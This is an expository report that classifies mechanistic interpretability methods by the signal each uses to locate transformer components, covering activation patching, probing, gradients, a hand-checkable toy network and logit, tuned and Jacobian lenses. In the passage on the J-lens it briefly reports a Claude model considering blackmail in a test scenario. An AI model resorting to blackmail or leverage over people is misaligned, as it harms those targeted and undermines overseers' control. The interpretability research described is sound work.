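# Classifying mechanistic interpretability methods by the signal used to locate internal components

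## Transformer components and what it means to locate one

Mechanistic interpretability studies how the internal parts of a neural network produce its outputs. Much of this work begins with a search for the few parts that matter to one behavior, such as refusing a harmful request or recalling which city a landmark is in. The search is needed because a large language model has hundreds or thousands of attention heads and far more neurons. Dozens of methods exist for this search. Most measure some quantity, the method's signal, for every candidate part and keep the parts where the signal is largest. Two methods with different signals can pick out different parts of the same model for the same behavior.

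Researchers mean different things by "locate". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes localization as identifying the components where a behavior is most decodable or most causally influential. These are quite different findings. The word "mechanistic" is also ambiguous. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes a narrow technical sense, which requires a causal claim, from a broad sense that covers any description of a model's activations or weights.

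### The parts of a transformer

The transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a running sum, which is the most useful description for interpretability. Each token starts as a vector, its embedding, and a stack of layers changes that vector only by adding to it. The running sum at each token position is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and writes to it.

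A layer makes two additions. First come its attention heads, then its MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward network):

r_mid = r + h₁ + h₂ + … + h_H

r_next = r_mid + MLP(r_mid)

Here r is the residual stream as it enters the layer, and h₁ to h_H are the outputs of the layer's H attention heads.

Attention heads carry information between positions. At each position, a head computes attention weights over that position and the earlier ones, then adds up transformed copies of the vectors at those positions, scaled by the weights. The query and key matrices determine the attention weights, and the value and output matrices determine what the head copies.

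The MLP works on one position at a time, and it consists of neurons. Neuron j has a vector of input weights, k_j, and a vector of output weights, v_j. Its activation n_j is a single number:

n_j = g(r_mid · k_j)

MLP(r_mid) = n₁v₁ + n₂v₂ + … + n_Kv_K

where g is a nonlinear function and K is the number of neurons in the layer. The input weights act as a pattern detector. When the pattern is there, the neuron adds its output vector to the stream, scaled by the activation. (Many recent models give each neuron a second set of input weights that works as a gate, which complicates the formula but leaves the reading and writing as they are.) A method can therefore score a neuron by its activation, by either of its weight vectors, or by some mixture of these.

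After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the residual stream into one score per vocabulary token, the logit. The logit of token w is the dot product of the final vector with u_w, the column of the matrix that belongs to w, and a function called softmax converts all the logits into probabilities. Since the final vector is a sum, so is the logit:

logit(w) = (embedding + all head outputs + all MLP outputs) · u_w

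This identity lets researchers speak of one head's contribution to a prediction, with two caveats. First, a normalization step rescales the stream before each block reads it and again before the unembedding, so the split into contributions is exact only if one treats the scaling factor as a constant. Second, each term covers only what a component writes directly to the output. A head in layer 3 may also change what a neuron in layer 10 computes, but that effect is counted in the neuron's term.

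Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that networks store more features than they have neurons, as overlapping directions in the activation space. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separately trained network meant to pull these apart, though how well it does so is in dispute. It rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few learned features:

x ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + constant

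Each f_j is a fixed direction, and each a_j measures how strongly that feature is active on the current input. Most of the a_j are zero. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for finding and changing parts of language models, reports that there are typically 16 to 128 times as many features as dimensions in the vector they describe. Methods score SAE features in the same way as neurons, although the features are not part of the original model.

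In this report, a component is any internal part of a network that a method can score, such as a layer's state, a head, a neuron, an SAE feature, a weight, or a connection between two parts.

### Four choices behind a score

Locating a behavior means scoring every candidate component, then keeping either the top few or all those above a threshold. The score depends on the choice of component type, data, target and signal.

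A much-studied task illustrates all four. The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" should continue with "Mary". A researcher might score attention heads (the component type) on many such sentences, each paired with a sentence that has different names (the data). The target could be the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The signal could be how far that difference falls when the researcher replaces a head's output with its output on the paired sentence. Another researcher could keep the heads, sentences and target but score each head by the size of its output, and get a different ranking.

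Component type sets the resolution of the search, which *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) calls granularity. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) compares the options. Whole layers are few, so even a slow method can cover them, but each carries so many features that finding the right layer explains little. Neurons are fine-grained and easy to list, but they mix unrelated concepts. Heads are far fewer than neurons, though each one outputs a whole vector and nearly always has several functions. Directions that do not line up with single neurons may match concepts better, but there are infinitely many, so a researcher must first learn candidates with a probe or an SAE. Because a search over neurons can only return neurons, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and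 colleagues, 2026) proposes that researchers treat the component type as a hypothesis and test it against neighboring types. It cites recordings from the prefrontal cortex, where experimenters could still decode an animal's task from the neuron population after excluding every neuron that was selective on its own.

The data determine which behavior is studied, often more narrowly than the researcher intends. Many methods compare the main input with a contrast input, changed so that the behavior disappears or reverses. This comparison can only reveal components that respond to the change. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example "The Colosseum is in". Comparing it with "The Louvre is in" locates the components that handle the landmark. Comparing it with the same phrase in Italian locates the components that store the language of the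 prompt, but may miss those that recall the fact.

The researcher must also choose a target, the number whose cause they want to find, such as a logit, a probability or a loss. A single logit is an awkward target because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The difference between two logits avoids this problem. If both logits belong to names, the difference also cancels the contribution of components that favor names in general over other words. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use such a difference in *MIB*, a benchmark for localization methods, but acknowledge that no metric is perfect and that the metric, like the contrast input, defines the task.

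The signal is the quantity a method measures. It may be a component's output projected onto the vocabulary, the size of an activation, the performance of a separate predictor that reads some property from a vector, the change in the target after an intervention, the gradient of the target, or a share of credit computed with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. Published lists group these differently. Zhang and colleagues have six families of localizing methods, while the method library of *Mechanist* (2026), an AI system that runs interpretability experiments, has eleven. Some signals are calculated without the target. The size of an activation, for example, is the same whichever logit the researcher is studying.

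The cutoff for which components to keep is also arbitrary. A ranking has a top ten even when no component matters much, and a threshold is useful only if the scores have a meaningful scale. The MIB benchmark avoids relying on a single cutoff by testing each method's selections at ten sizes, from a thousandth of the model's connections to all of them.

### Present, used, or able to change the behavior

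A high score might mean that a component contains information about the behavior, that the model uses the component to produce the behavior, or that changing the component would change the behavior. Some of these can be true of a component while others are false.

The best-known gap is between the information a component contains and the information the model uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count objects in simple synthetic images. In the final layers, a linear predictor could read the total count from the vector at an object's position with more than 90% accuracy, but replacing that vector with one from an image with a different count didn't change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the predictor did poorly, but replacing one object's vector flipped the answer from 1 to 2, even though that object was in the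 same place in both images. Huang and Chang suggest, as a preliminary explanation, that by the final layers attention no longer passes on the information from those positions. The mismatch held across the 20 image pairs they tried.

Whether a model uses a component is easier to confuse with whether changing that component can change behavior, since researchers study both by intervening. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) examined an SAE feature in the language model Gemma 2 2B-IT that earlier researchers had linked to unfamiliar names. The feature separates unknown from known entities with a score of 0.745, where 0.5 is chance. Pushing the model hard along the feature's direction raised the share of questions it declined to answer from 33% to 79%, but this took the feature far beyond any value it reaches on ordinary text. When Che and Li set the feature near the top of its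 natural range, the share changed by 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. The same kind of test on a direction tied to refusing instructions produced a rise of 29 points, so the test could detect an effect. A strong push can evidently work through pathways that the model does not normally rely on.

Researchers may also find where a model does something and still have trouble changing it there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used causal tracing to locate 652 facts in GPT-J. This method scrambles the subject of a prompt, then restores internal states to see which ones bring back the right answer. The researchers then edited each fact at various layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing score raised this to 94.8%. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion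 Language Models* (2026) makes it less likely that tracing simply gives the wrong location, at least for the two models it covers. Tracing, gradients and knockouts agreed closely on the location, with rank correlations of .90 to .98, but the best layers for editing still varied with the model. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, all five models determined the sign in late layers, along a single direction. But steerability from the same intervention at those layers ranged from 4% to 93%, partly because several components wrote the same sign.

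*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) uses refusal to illustrate what researchers can conclude from each kind of evidence. If a layer's activations predict refusal, then refusal can be decoded from that layer, but it doesn't follow that the layer computes it. If intervening on the layer changes refusal, researchers can conclude that the intervention has this effect under the conditions tested, but not that they have found the refusal mechanism.

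### Necessity and sufficiency

A component that a model uses for a behavior may be necessary, sufficient, or both. It is necessary if the behavior fails when a researcher removes it. It is sufficient if the behavior survives when the researcher keeps only that component, or if the behavior appears when the researcher restores the component in a run that lacked it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither property implies the other. If the output requires both A and B, as in an AND gate, removing either one breaks the behavior, so both are necessary, but restoring A alone doesn't bring the behavior back while B is missing. If either A or B is enough, as in an OR gate, restoring either one brings the behavior back, but removing only one does no damage because the other still produces it. Transformers contain structures like the OR gate. Some "backup" heads do little until a researcher disables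 the head that normally performs the task, and then partly take over.

Che and Li found both patterns with directions that separate known from unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the direction's value from a question about an unknown entity into a matched question about a known one reproduced 0.89 of the normal difference between the two questions in declining to answer. Copying the value from the known question into the unknown one removed only 0.07 of that difference. In Gemma, the corresponding figures were 0.27 and 0.61. Either test alone would have given opposite impressions of the two models.

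Of the two versions of sufficiency, keeping only the component is a stricter test than restoring it. Restoring a late component also restores the effects of the upstream components that fed into it, so the late component can pass the test while earlier ones remain just as necessary. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) applies the stricter test to groups of MLP neurons by zeroing all other neurons in the chosen layers except a few that are always on. As a check, it then zeroes the group as well. If the prediction still survives, the layers did not matter for this prompt, and the group's apparent sufficiency is uninformative.

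### A network small enough to check by hand

For a trained model nobody knows the correct ranking in advance. A made-up network with seven units gets around this, because its whole computation fits in three lines. The upstream units are a, b, c, e1 and e2. Two downstream units, d and m, read from them, and F is the target:

d = 3c

m = min(1, e1 + e2)

F = b + d + 4m

F stands in for a logit difference. The network shows the behavior on a main input, and F is much lower on a contrast input.

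| Unit | Main input | Contrast input | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | −10 | large and unused |
| b | 2 | 2 | direct |
| c | 1 | 0 | indirect, through d |
| e1 | 1 | 0 | redundant with e2 |
| e2 | 1 | 0 | redundant with e1 |
| d | 3 | 0 | passes on c |
| m | 1 | 0 | passes on e1 or e2 |
| **F** | **9** | **2** | target |

Unit a has by far the largest value, and its sign distinguishes the two inputs, but nothing downstream depends on it. Unit b feeds directly into the target and has the same value on both inputs, like a component that handles something the two prompts share. Unit c reaches the target only through d, which triples it. Units e1 and e2 form the second kind of gate, where either one is enough, because each alone raises m to its maximum of 1.

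## The grouping by signal and the alternatives to it

In the seven-unit network, a ranking by size puts a first. A ranking by how far F falls when a unit takes its contrast value puts m first, with a drop of 4, and scores a at zero. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because they measure different things. The basic argument for sorting methods by signal is that it explains why two searches of the same model can return different parts. Reviewers have also sorted these methods in several other ways, some of which split up methods that a grouping by signal puts together.

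### Two lists from 2026

Zhang and colleagues wrote their survey for people who want to improve a model by changing its internals. They criticize earlier reviews for blurring diagnosis and intervention, so they separate methods for locating a component from methods for steering the model afterwards. They sort the locating methods into six families: magnitude analysis, causal attribution, gradient detection, probing, vocabulary projection and circuit discovery. They sort the steering methods into three families, and tag more than 200 papers with the locating and steering methods used in each.

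Each of the first five families has its own signal, but circuit discovery doesn't. It looks for a set of connections that together preserve the behavior, and it scores each connection by intervening on it or by estimating the intervention's effect from gradients. It counts as a separate family because it produces a network of connections rather than a ranking of parts.

The library in *Mechanist* serves a software agent that has to pick a method, run it and try something else if it fails. It holds 32 methods in eleven families. Each method comes with code and with notes on its inputs, outputs, common failures and possible adjustments. All six of the survey's families reappear under the same names, and five are new:

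- Representation and parameter analysis describes a concept as a direction in activation space, or a learned behavior as the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning.
- Feature dictionary learning covers sparse autoencoders and their relatives.
- SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides credit for an output among the features of the input.
- Neural feature learning compares two summaries of the input directions that a network emphasizes. One is WᵀW, computed from a layer's weights W. The other is the average of ggᵀ over many inputs, where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the input.
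- The multimodal family attaches verbal descriptions to units in vision models.

The survey also includes some of these additions but places them differently. Zhang and colleagues treat an SAE feature as a kind of component that other methods can score, and they put vector arithmetic on activations in the steering half. The difference makes sense given the two purposes. An agent that is going to score features must first know how to obtain them, while a reader who wants to repair a model needs to know which methods locate components and which change them.

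The first six families in the table below appear in both lists, and the last five appear only in *Mechanist*. The final column gives the strongest claim that a high score supports without further tests.

| Family | Signal | Data needed | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary projection | Token scores from multiplying a vector by the unembedding matrix | Prompts, or none if the vector is a weight | Read through the output matrix, the vector favors these tokens |
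| Magnitude analysis | Size or frequency of activations, size of weights, distance between layer states | Prompts that bring out the behavior, or none for weights | The component is unusually large or active here |
| Probing | Accuracy of a separate predictor | Labeled examples | This kind of predictor can recover the property from the vector |
| Gradient detection | Slope of the target with respect to the component | Prompts and a target | A small change here would move the target |
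| Causal attribution | Change in the target after an intervention | Prompts, a target and a replacement value | This replacement changes the target on these prompts |
| Circuit discovery | Measured or estimated effect of each connection | Usually pairs of main and contrast inputs, and a target | If a test confirms it, the chosen connections together preserve the behavior |
| Representation and parameter analysis | A direction in activation space, or a difference in weights | Contrasting prompts, or two versions of a model | If steering works, adding the direction is enough to alter the behavior |
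| Feature dictionary learning | Activations of learned features | A large sample of activations for training | A sum of a few features approximates the vector |
| SHAP | Shapley value of each input feature | Inputs and a baseline | The feature receives this share of the credit, given the baseline |
| Neural feature learning | Main directions of WᵀW or of the averaged ggᵀ | Weights, or a sample of inputs | The network emphasizes these directions |
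| Multimodal methods | Match between a unit's activations and text embeddings | Images and a list of concepts | The description fits what activates the unit |

The data column matters because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the relevant components stay inactive if the prompts never elicit the behavior, and a search by activation size will then miss them.

### Sorting by purpose, by component or by conclusion

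The simplest alternative groups methods by whether the researcher changes anything inside the model. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, call this a method's causal nature, which ranges from observation to intervention. They also classify methods by learning phase, locality and comprehensiveness. Learning phase separates methods for trained models ("post-hoc") from those that make a model easier to interpret while it trains. Locality ranges from a single neuron to the whole model, and comprehensiveness from a partial insight to a full explanation. For example, projecting layer states onto the vocabulary is observational, post-hoc, global and partial.

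These dimensions are not equally useful. Ten of the eleven kinds of method in their table are post-hoc. Probing is labeled "both" for locality and for comprehensiveness, because researchers use probes on single features and on model-wide patterns. Two different techniques, collecting real inputs that activate a neuron and generating artificial ones, receive identical labels. Bereska and Gavves acknowledge that the labels describe general tendencies.

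Ferrando and colleagues divide methods by what the researcher wants to know. One part of their primer covers locating the inputs or components responsible for a prediction, and another covers decoding the information that a representation holds. Vocabulary projection falls under both, although it uses the same signal each time. A component with output o directly adds o · u_w to the logit of token w, where u_w is that token's column of the unembedding matrix. If w is the token the model predicted, this product helps to locate the prediction's source, and the primer discusses this use alongside patching. If the researcher computes the product for every token in the vocabulary and lists the highest, they are decoding what the component's output seems to be about, which belongs with probing.

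A more practical version of this idea groups methods by research task, such as identifying a model's features, tracing a circuit, or checking whether the same features or circuits appear in other models. This suits a newcomer with a project in mind, but it lists the most versatile methods several times.

In their survey of causal units, Mueller and colleagues sort methods by the kind of component the researcher scores. They call these components "mediators", a term from the study of causation for anything that lies on the path from a cause to its effect. They divide methods first by the type of mediator, then by how the researcher searches among mediators of that type. The two divisions are related because neurons can be tested as they are, while directions have to be learned first. Training an SAE is therefore a way to produce candidate mediators, which is why they call SAEs correlational.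 They present the scheme as a remedy for a field in which most studies devise their own evaluations and often leave the causal unit undefined.

The remaining schemes sort by conclusion. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, borrow two terms from statistics. An estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it exactly, and an estimator is a procedure that approximates it from data. They sort methods into five groups by the estimand each implicitly has:

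- Feature attribution, which includes gradients and SHAP, estimates how sensitive the output is to the input near one example, or an input's contribution relative to a chosen baseline.
- Probing, which for them includes vocabulary projection, estimates whether some simple predictor can read a concept from a representation.
- Causal and circuit-based methods estimate the effect of replacing an internal state.
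- Structured decomposition, such as an SAE, finds whatever factors its training objective rewards.
- A group of theory-based methods recovers structure up to a stated ambiguity, provided certain assumptions hold.

They also place methods on computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. Its rungs are association, intervention and counterfactuals (claims about what would have happened in a particular case).

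Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to see whether researchers claim more than their methods support. Roughly half were worded in a way that could be read as a claim on a higher rung than the method had reached. This evidence is suggestive at best, because language models did the labeling and judged the strength of a claim largely from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which authors may use out of habit. Still, the result shows how easily a reader could misjudge what a method has established.

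Some methods are hard to place on the ladder. Joshi and colleagues class SHAP as associational because it does not intervene on the process that generated the data. But they put changing a prompt on the second rung, and SHAP also works by changing inputs. Ferrando and colleagues say perturbation methods like SHAP relate directly to causal interventions.

Disputes over where a model stores a fact have similarly produced three meanings of "localized". Knowledge is representationally localized if it can be recovered from a small set of units. It is causally localized if intervening on a small set changes how the model expresses it. It is editably localized if updating a small region of the model's own weights changes that knowledge and leaves the rest alone. No signal in either of the 2026 lists directly measures editable localization. A researcher can establish it only by making the edit and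 comparing the result with edits elsewhere.

### Activation patching under each scheme

Activation patching replaces a component's value in one run with its value from a run on another input. Ferrando and colleagues, like Bereska and Gavves, use the term more broadly to include replacement with zeros, averages or noise. Activation patching is a convenient test case because every scheme includes it.

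| Sorted by | Where patching falls | What this reveals | What this hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Causal attribution | The score is a measured change in the target | Component type, and which run received the patch |
| Four dimensions | Intervention, post-hoc, local, partial | The researcher altered a trained model and learned about one part of it | What was measured |
| Locating or decoding | Locating | The score concerns responsibility for a prediction | What information the component carries |
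| Research task | Mainly tracing circuits | Why someone would use it | Its use for testing single features |
| Component and search | No single place, since it can score any mediator | A score for a layer and a score for a neuron concern different things | How it compares with signals that involve no intervention |
| Estimand | Causal and circuit-based, second rung | The result is an effect of this replacement on these prompts | Whether the result is one component or a whole circuit |
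| Kind of localization | Causal | The score is no guide to where an edit will work | Whether the test was for necessity or sufficiency |

The fifth row needs some explanation. Mueller and colleagues define the indirect effect of a mediator z as

IE = m(z keeps its natural value z₁) − m(z is set to z₂)

where m is the output being measured and the input stays the same. The formula leaves open whether z is a neuron or a layer and whether z₂ comes from another prompt, an average or zero. Patching is one way to fill in z₂. Sorting by component therefore draws attention to choices that the label "causal attribution" leaves out.

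None of the headings distinguishes the two directions of patching, although the choice of direction can change the result. In the seven-unit network, giving e1 its contrast value during the main run leaves F at 9, because e2 alone keeps m at its maximum. Giving e1 its main value during the contrast run raises F from 2 to 6. The scores are therefore 0 and 4, even though the unit, the pair of inputs and the signal are the same. Bereska and Gavves explain this difference in their discussion of patching but don't include it in their four dimensions.

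Researchers also disagree about what patching can prove. Joshi and colleagues hold that it identifies a component sufficient to shift the output, and that necessity belongs on the counterfactual rung because it concerns what would have happened on a particular run. Zhang and colleagues say that removing a component tests necessity. *Mechanist* likewise describes interventions as direct tests of necessity or sufficiency, subject to the choice of counterfactual and control.

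Whether an intervention can show that a component is necessary depends partly on the definition. If "necessary" means that the behavior usually fails without the component, an intervention can measure it. The stricter sense requires an account of what stays fixed while the component changes. Here a neural network seems easier to study than a patient or an economy, since a researcher can rerun it on the same prompt with one value changed. It isn't obvious what a counterfactual would add to that. Joshi and colleagues say it is an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers. Either way, as they also warn, a successful patch doesn't rule out that a different component would have passed the same test.

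### Whether signal should come first

A signal has much the same weaknesses whatever component it scores. A later layer can cancel a large activation, whether it comes from a neuron, a head or an SAE feature. A gradient describes the effect of a small change, so it can give a wrong estimate for a large one. A reader who knows this can apply it to an unfamiliar gradient method. Grouping by component would mean repeating the warning under every heading, since Zhang and colleagues report gradient scores for input embeddings, layer states, neurons, heads and weight matrices.

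Signal is also the easiest property to agree on, because anyone with the code can check whether a method trained a predictor, computed a slope or reran the model with a changed value. It is much harder to agree on whether a method is "comprehensive" or whether its result shows necessity. The signal largely determines what a method needs too, such as labeled examples or a backward pass through the model.

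The main objection is that a signal is only a way of obtaining a number. In the terms of Joshi and colleagues, it groups methods by estimator, while the conclusion depends on the estimand. Zhang and colleagues show how two signals can have the same aim. If a component's value changes from o to o + Δ, then for small changes

F(o + Δ) − F(o) ≈ (gradient of F at o) · Δ

The left side is what patching measures and the right side is a gradient score, so a strict grouping by signal puts the estimate and the quantity it estimates in different families. *Mechanist* lists attribution patching, which uses this approximation, under causal attribution in its library, but puts the closely related relevance patching under gradient detection. The opposite problem occurs when one signal is used to answer two questions, as in the two uses of vocabulary projection and the two patches of e1.

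Neither list consistently groups methods by signal. Feature dictionary learning is defined by what it prepares, and the multimodal family by the models it applies to. *Mechanist* draws on an index of about 13,000 studies for its hypotheses. The index classifies each study by object of study and application as well as by method, so its builders did not expect the method alone to be enough.

Still, the objections mostly show that grouping by signal is not enough on its own. The groups can easily be subdivided by component type, replacement value and direction of patching. Grouping methods first by the conclusions they support would require settling what counts as an intervention or as necessity, and the reviewers have not settled either. For methods that rank components, signal is the better first division, as long as readers don't treat a group's name as a statement of what its results prove.

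Grouping strictly by signal would also shorten the lists. Circuit discovery methods would fall under interventions or gradients, depending on how they score connections. Dictionary learning would become a way of making new components to score. Probing and the search for directions would form one group, because a linear probe defines a direction. The Shapley value would remain a separate category, because it averages a part's contribution over many combinations of the others and can divide credit among heads or neurons as well as inputs.

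## Projection onto the vocabulary

A model normally multiplies only its final residual-stream vector by the unembedding matrix. A researcher can do the same to any vector h of the same length, such as a layer's state, a head's output, a neuron's output weights or an SAE feature. This gives each token w a score h · u_w, where u_w is the token's unembedding vector. The researcher can then read the highest-scoring tokens or rank components by the score of a chosen token. Unlike a trained probe, this method needs no labeled examples, and its basic form needs no training.

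### Layer states: the logit lens

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. The post takes the state after each of GPT-2's 48 layers and applies the model's final step to it, skipping any layers in between. This gives a guess about the next token at every layer and position.

In the earliest layers, the predictions were often nonsense. In higher layers they were words of roughly the right kind, and by the middle of the network the model's final prediction usually ranked near the top. For example, after the text "GPT-3, an aut", an early top prediction was "oreceptor", which changed to "oregressive" in later layers.

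To locate a behavior this way, a researcher looks for the layer where the relevant token rises in the ranking. The information may have been present much earlier, so this layer is a poor guide to where the model stored it. In another of the post's examples, one sentence contains the phrase "when people say plasma" and the next repeats it. GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the word reaches the top of the ranking only in the very last layers. The model evidently stored the word somewhere and retrieved it late.

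The lens would not work on every possible model. A model could produce the same outputs as GPT-2 while rotating its vectors at every layer, and applying the unembedding matrix to its intermediate states would then give meaningless results. The post gives two reasons why this mostly doesn't happen. Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, so a direction keeps its meaning unless something changes it. Training also penalizes large weights, which favors many small changes over a few big ones. Some models depart from these tendencies.

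### The normalization step

Before the unembedding, the model normalizes the vector, and a careful projection has to do so too. Many current models use RMS normalization:

N(h) = Γh / r(h)

Here r(h) is the root mean square of the vector's entries, and Γ is a learned gain that rescales each coordinate. GPT-2 uses layer normalization, which also subtracts the mean of the entries and adds a learned bias. As *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) points out, the divisor r(h) is positive and the same for every token in the vocabulary, so it can't change the ranking. It does change the probabilities, because it scales the gaps between logits, and softmax gives a more confident prediction when those gaps are larger. The gain can change both the ranking and the probabilities.

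Researchers handle normalization differently. The plots in nostalgebraist's post include it but leave out the learned gain and bias, while Zhang and colleagues' projection formula omits it altogether. At the last layer, the lens should reproduce the model's output exactly. This is easy to verify, and *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) checks it for every prompt.

Single components need different treatment. If a researcher divided each head's output by its own root mean square, a head that writes a vector v and a head that writes 50v would get the same score. The usual solution is to take the divisor from the complete final vector of the same run and use it for every component:

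contribution of output o to token w = (Γo / r(final vector)) · u_w

Even with the divisor frozen, these contributions don't predict the effect of removing a component, because removing it would also change the divisor.

### Lenses with a learned correction

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that the logit lens fails entirely on BLOOM and OPT, two families of open models, and that on other models it favors certain tokens and is unreliable in early layers.

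Information can be present in a model even when the lens fails to find it. *Senses Wide Shut* (2026) tested multimodal models, some of them on deliberately misleading inputs. In three of the models, the lens showed almost no trace of the correct answer at any layer, but linear probes decoded the misleading signal with 83% to 99% accuracy. The lens and the probes measured somewhat different things, but the gap is large enough to suggest that these models encode such information in directions that the unembedding matrix doesn't read.

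Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens for this problem in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). They project a corrected state Ah + b instead of h, training the matrix A and bias vector b for each layer so that the resulting prediction matches the model's final output as closely as possible. The matrix can undo a rotation or a change of scale between layers, and the bias can correct a constant offset. The corrected predictions improve steadily from layer to layer. On one passage in GPT-Neo-2.7B, the tuned lens gave interpretable predictions before layer 21, while the logit lens did not.

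A correction trained to match the final answer can learn to guess it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On one prompt, the model reaches the answer "red" by way of "Mars". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model onward, with "Mars" only at lower ranks in some layers. The plain logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red", but nothing intelligible before about 58%. In the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix did almost nothing, and the lens's advantage in predicting the output came from its bias term. The bias is the same for every input, so that advantage doesn't reflect the state under study.

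Their own alternative is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It replaces the trained matrix with an average of derivatives:

J = average of ∂(final state at this or a later position) / ∂(state at this layer)

The matrix J is an average over token positions and a thousand ordinary prompts. Its entries measure how a small change to the state h affects the final state. The researcher computes Jh, normalizes it and applies the unembedding matrix. If J is the identity matrix, the result is the ordinary logit lens.

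To compare the three lenses, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts requiring the model to work out a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The J-lens recovered these concepts most reliably on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets and substantial on four, and the tuned lens came last. On the multi-step prompts, removing a J-lens direction from the model's states changed the output about twice as much as removing the matching logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, so the lens that best predicts the output is apparently not the best one for finding intermediate steps.

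*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's request, suggests that training a matrix to match later states captures whatever the later layers usually compute, whereas a derivative describes the effect of a change too small to cause much further computation. The reviewer also notes that a J-lens restricted to the current position only mildly outperforms the logit lens in the tests, so most of the J-lens's gain over the logit lens comes from including effects on later tokens.

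It is less clear whether the J-lens works on all models. The reviewer replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, but the LessWrong post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports poor results on the much smaller GPT-2. Leaving the first tokens of each sequence out of the average improved the median rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, which was still roughly 100 times worse than the logit lens. All three lenses can only return single tokens. For example, when Claude was considering blackmail in a test scenario, the J-lens showed the fragments "black" and "ext".

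### English in the middle layers

The best-known finding from projecting layer states comes from Wendler and colleagues (2024), who, according to Zhang and colleagues, found three phases in multilingual models. The first layers deal with the surface form of the input language, the middle layers project to English words even when neither the input nor the answer is in English, and the last layers move to the target language. Zhang and colleagues take this as confirmation that English is the models' internal pivot.

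Later work is more cautious. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the English-like workspace a hypothesis about particular models. The reviewer of the Anthropic paper raises a problem with the measurement itself. A dot product depends on length as well as direction:

h · u_w = (length of h) × (length of u_w) × (cosine of the angle between them)

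If English tokens have longer columns in the unembedding matrix, their scores vary more, so they appear at the top of the list more often, even when the state doesn't point toward English. The reviewer still thinks the models probably represent concepts in English by default, though Chinese models may use a mixture of Chinese and English.

*The Latin Substrate* (2026) examines how models choose which script to write in. It looks for romanized word pieces only in the last ten layers, where they are legible, and treats them as evidence that the information is decodable, not that it causes the output. It seems right to interpret the English words in the same way. They show that a middle-layer state is closer to an English word than to its translation, as measured by the unembedding matrix, but showing that the model reasons through that word requires an intervention.

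### Heads, neurons and features

Applied to what a single component writes, projection becomes direct logit attribution. In the sentence about Mary and John, the score of a head with output o would be

o · (u_Mary − u_John)

with the normalization handled as above. A positive score means that the head's output directly raises "Mary" relative to "John".

Wang, Variengien and colleagues used such projections when they traced how GPT-2 small solves this task. According to Zhang and colleagues, they identified "name mover" heads, whose outputs project to the correct name, and "negative name mover" heads, which suppress it. The 2026 survey of language abilities cites later work in which the model reuses much of the same circuit on tasks with a similar structure. But projection finds only the end of the circuit. Other heads detect that "John" appears twice and turn the name movers' attention away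 from it. The model needs these heads to produce the answer, but projection misses them because they write little toward either name.

Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, applied the same arithmetic to whole attention layers. They asked Llama 3 8B Instruct to fill in "able" or "unable" in sentences such as "He slept well last night, yet he was ___ to run this morning". The attention outputs of layers 2, 3, 8, 10 and 12 tended to push toward "unable" whichever answer was correct, while those of layers 6, 7, 15 and 22 mostly pushed toward "able". Swapping the final token's state between paired sentences had little effect in the early layers and flipped the answer only around layer 15. The two results are compatible because a layer that pushes equally hard toward "unable" in both sentences contributes to the logits but can't explain why the answers differ.

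Neurons are simpler to analyze because a researcher can project their output weights without running the model. For neuron j with output weights v_j, the product v_j · u_w shows which tokens the neuron raises when its activation is positive. Geva and colleagues popularized this approach by describing MLPs as memories whose content is stored in the output weights. Many neurons raise a cluster of related words, such as "press", "news" and "media". On a particular input, the neuron's direct contribution is n_j (v_j · u_w), where n_j is its activation. In models with gated neurons, n_j can be negative, and the neuron then lowers the tokens it would otherwise raise.

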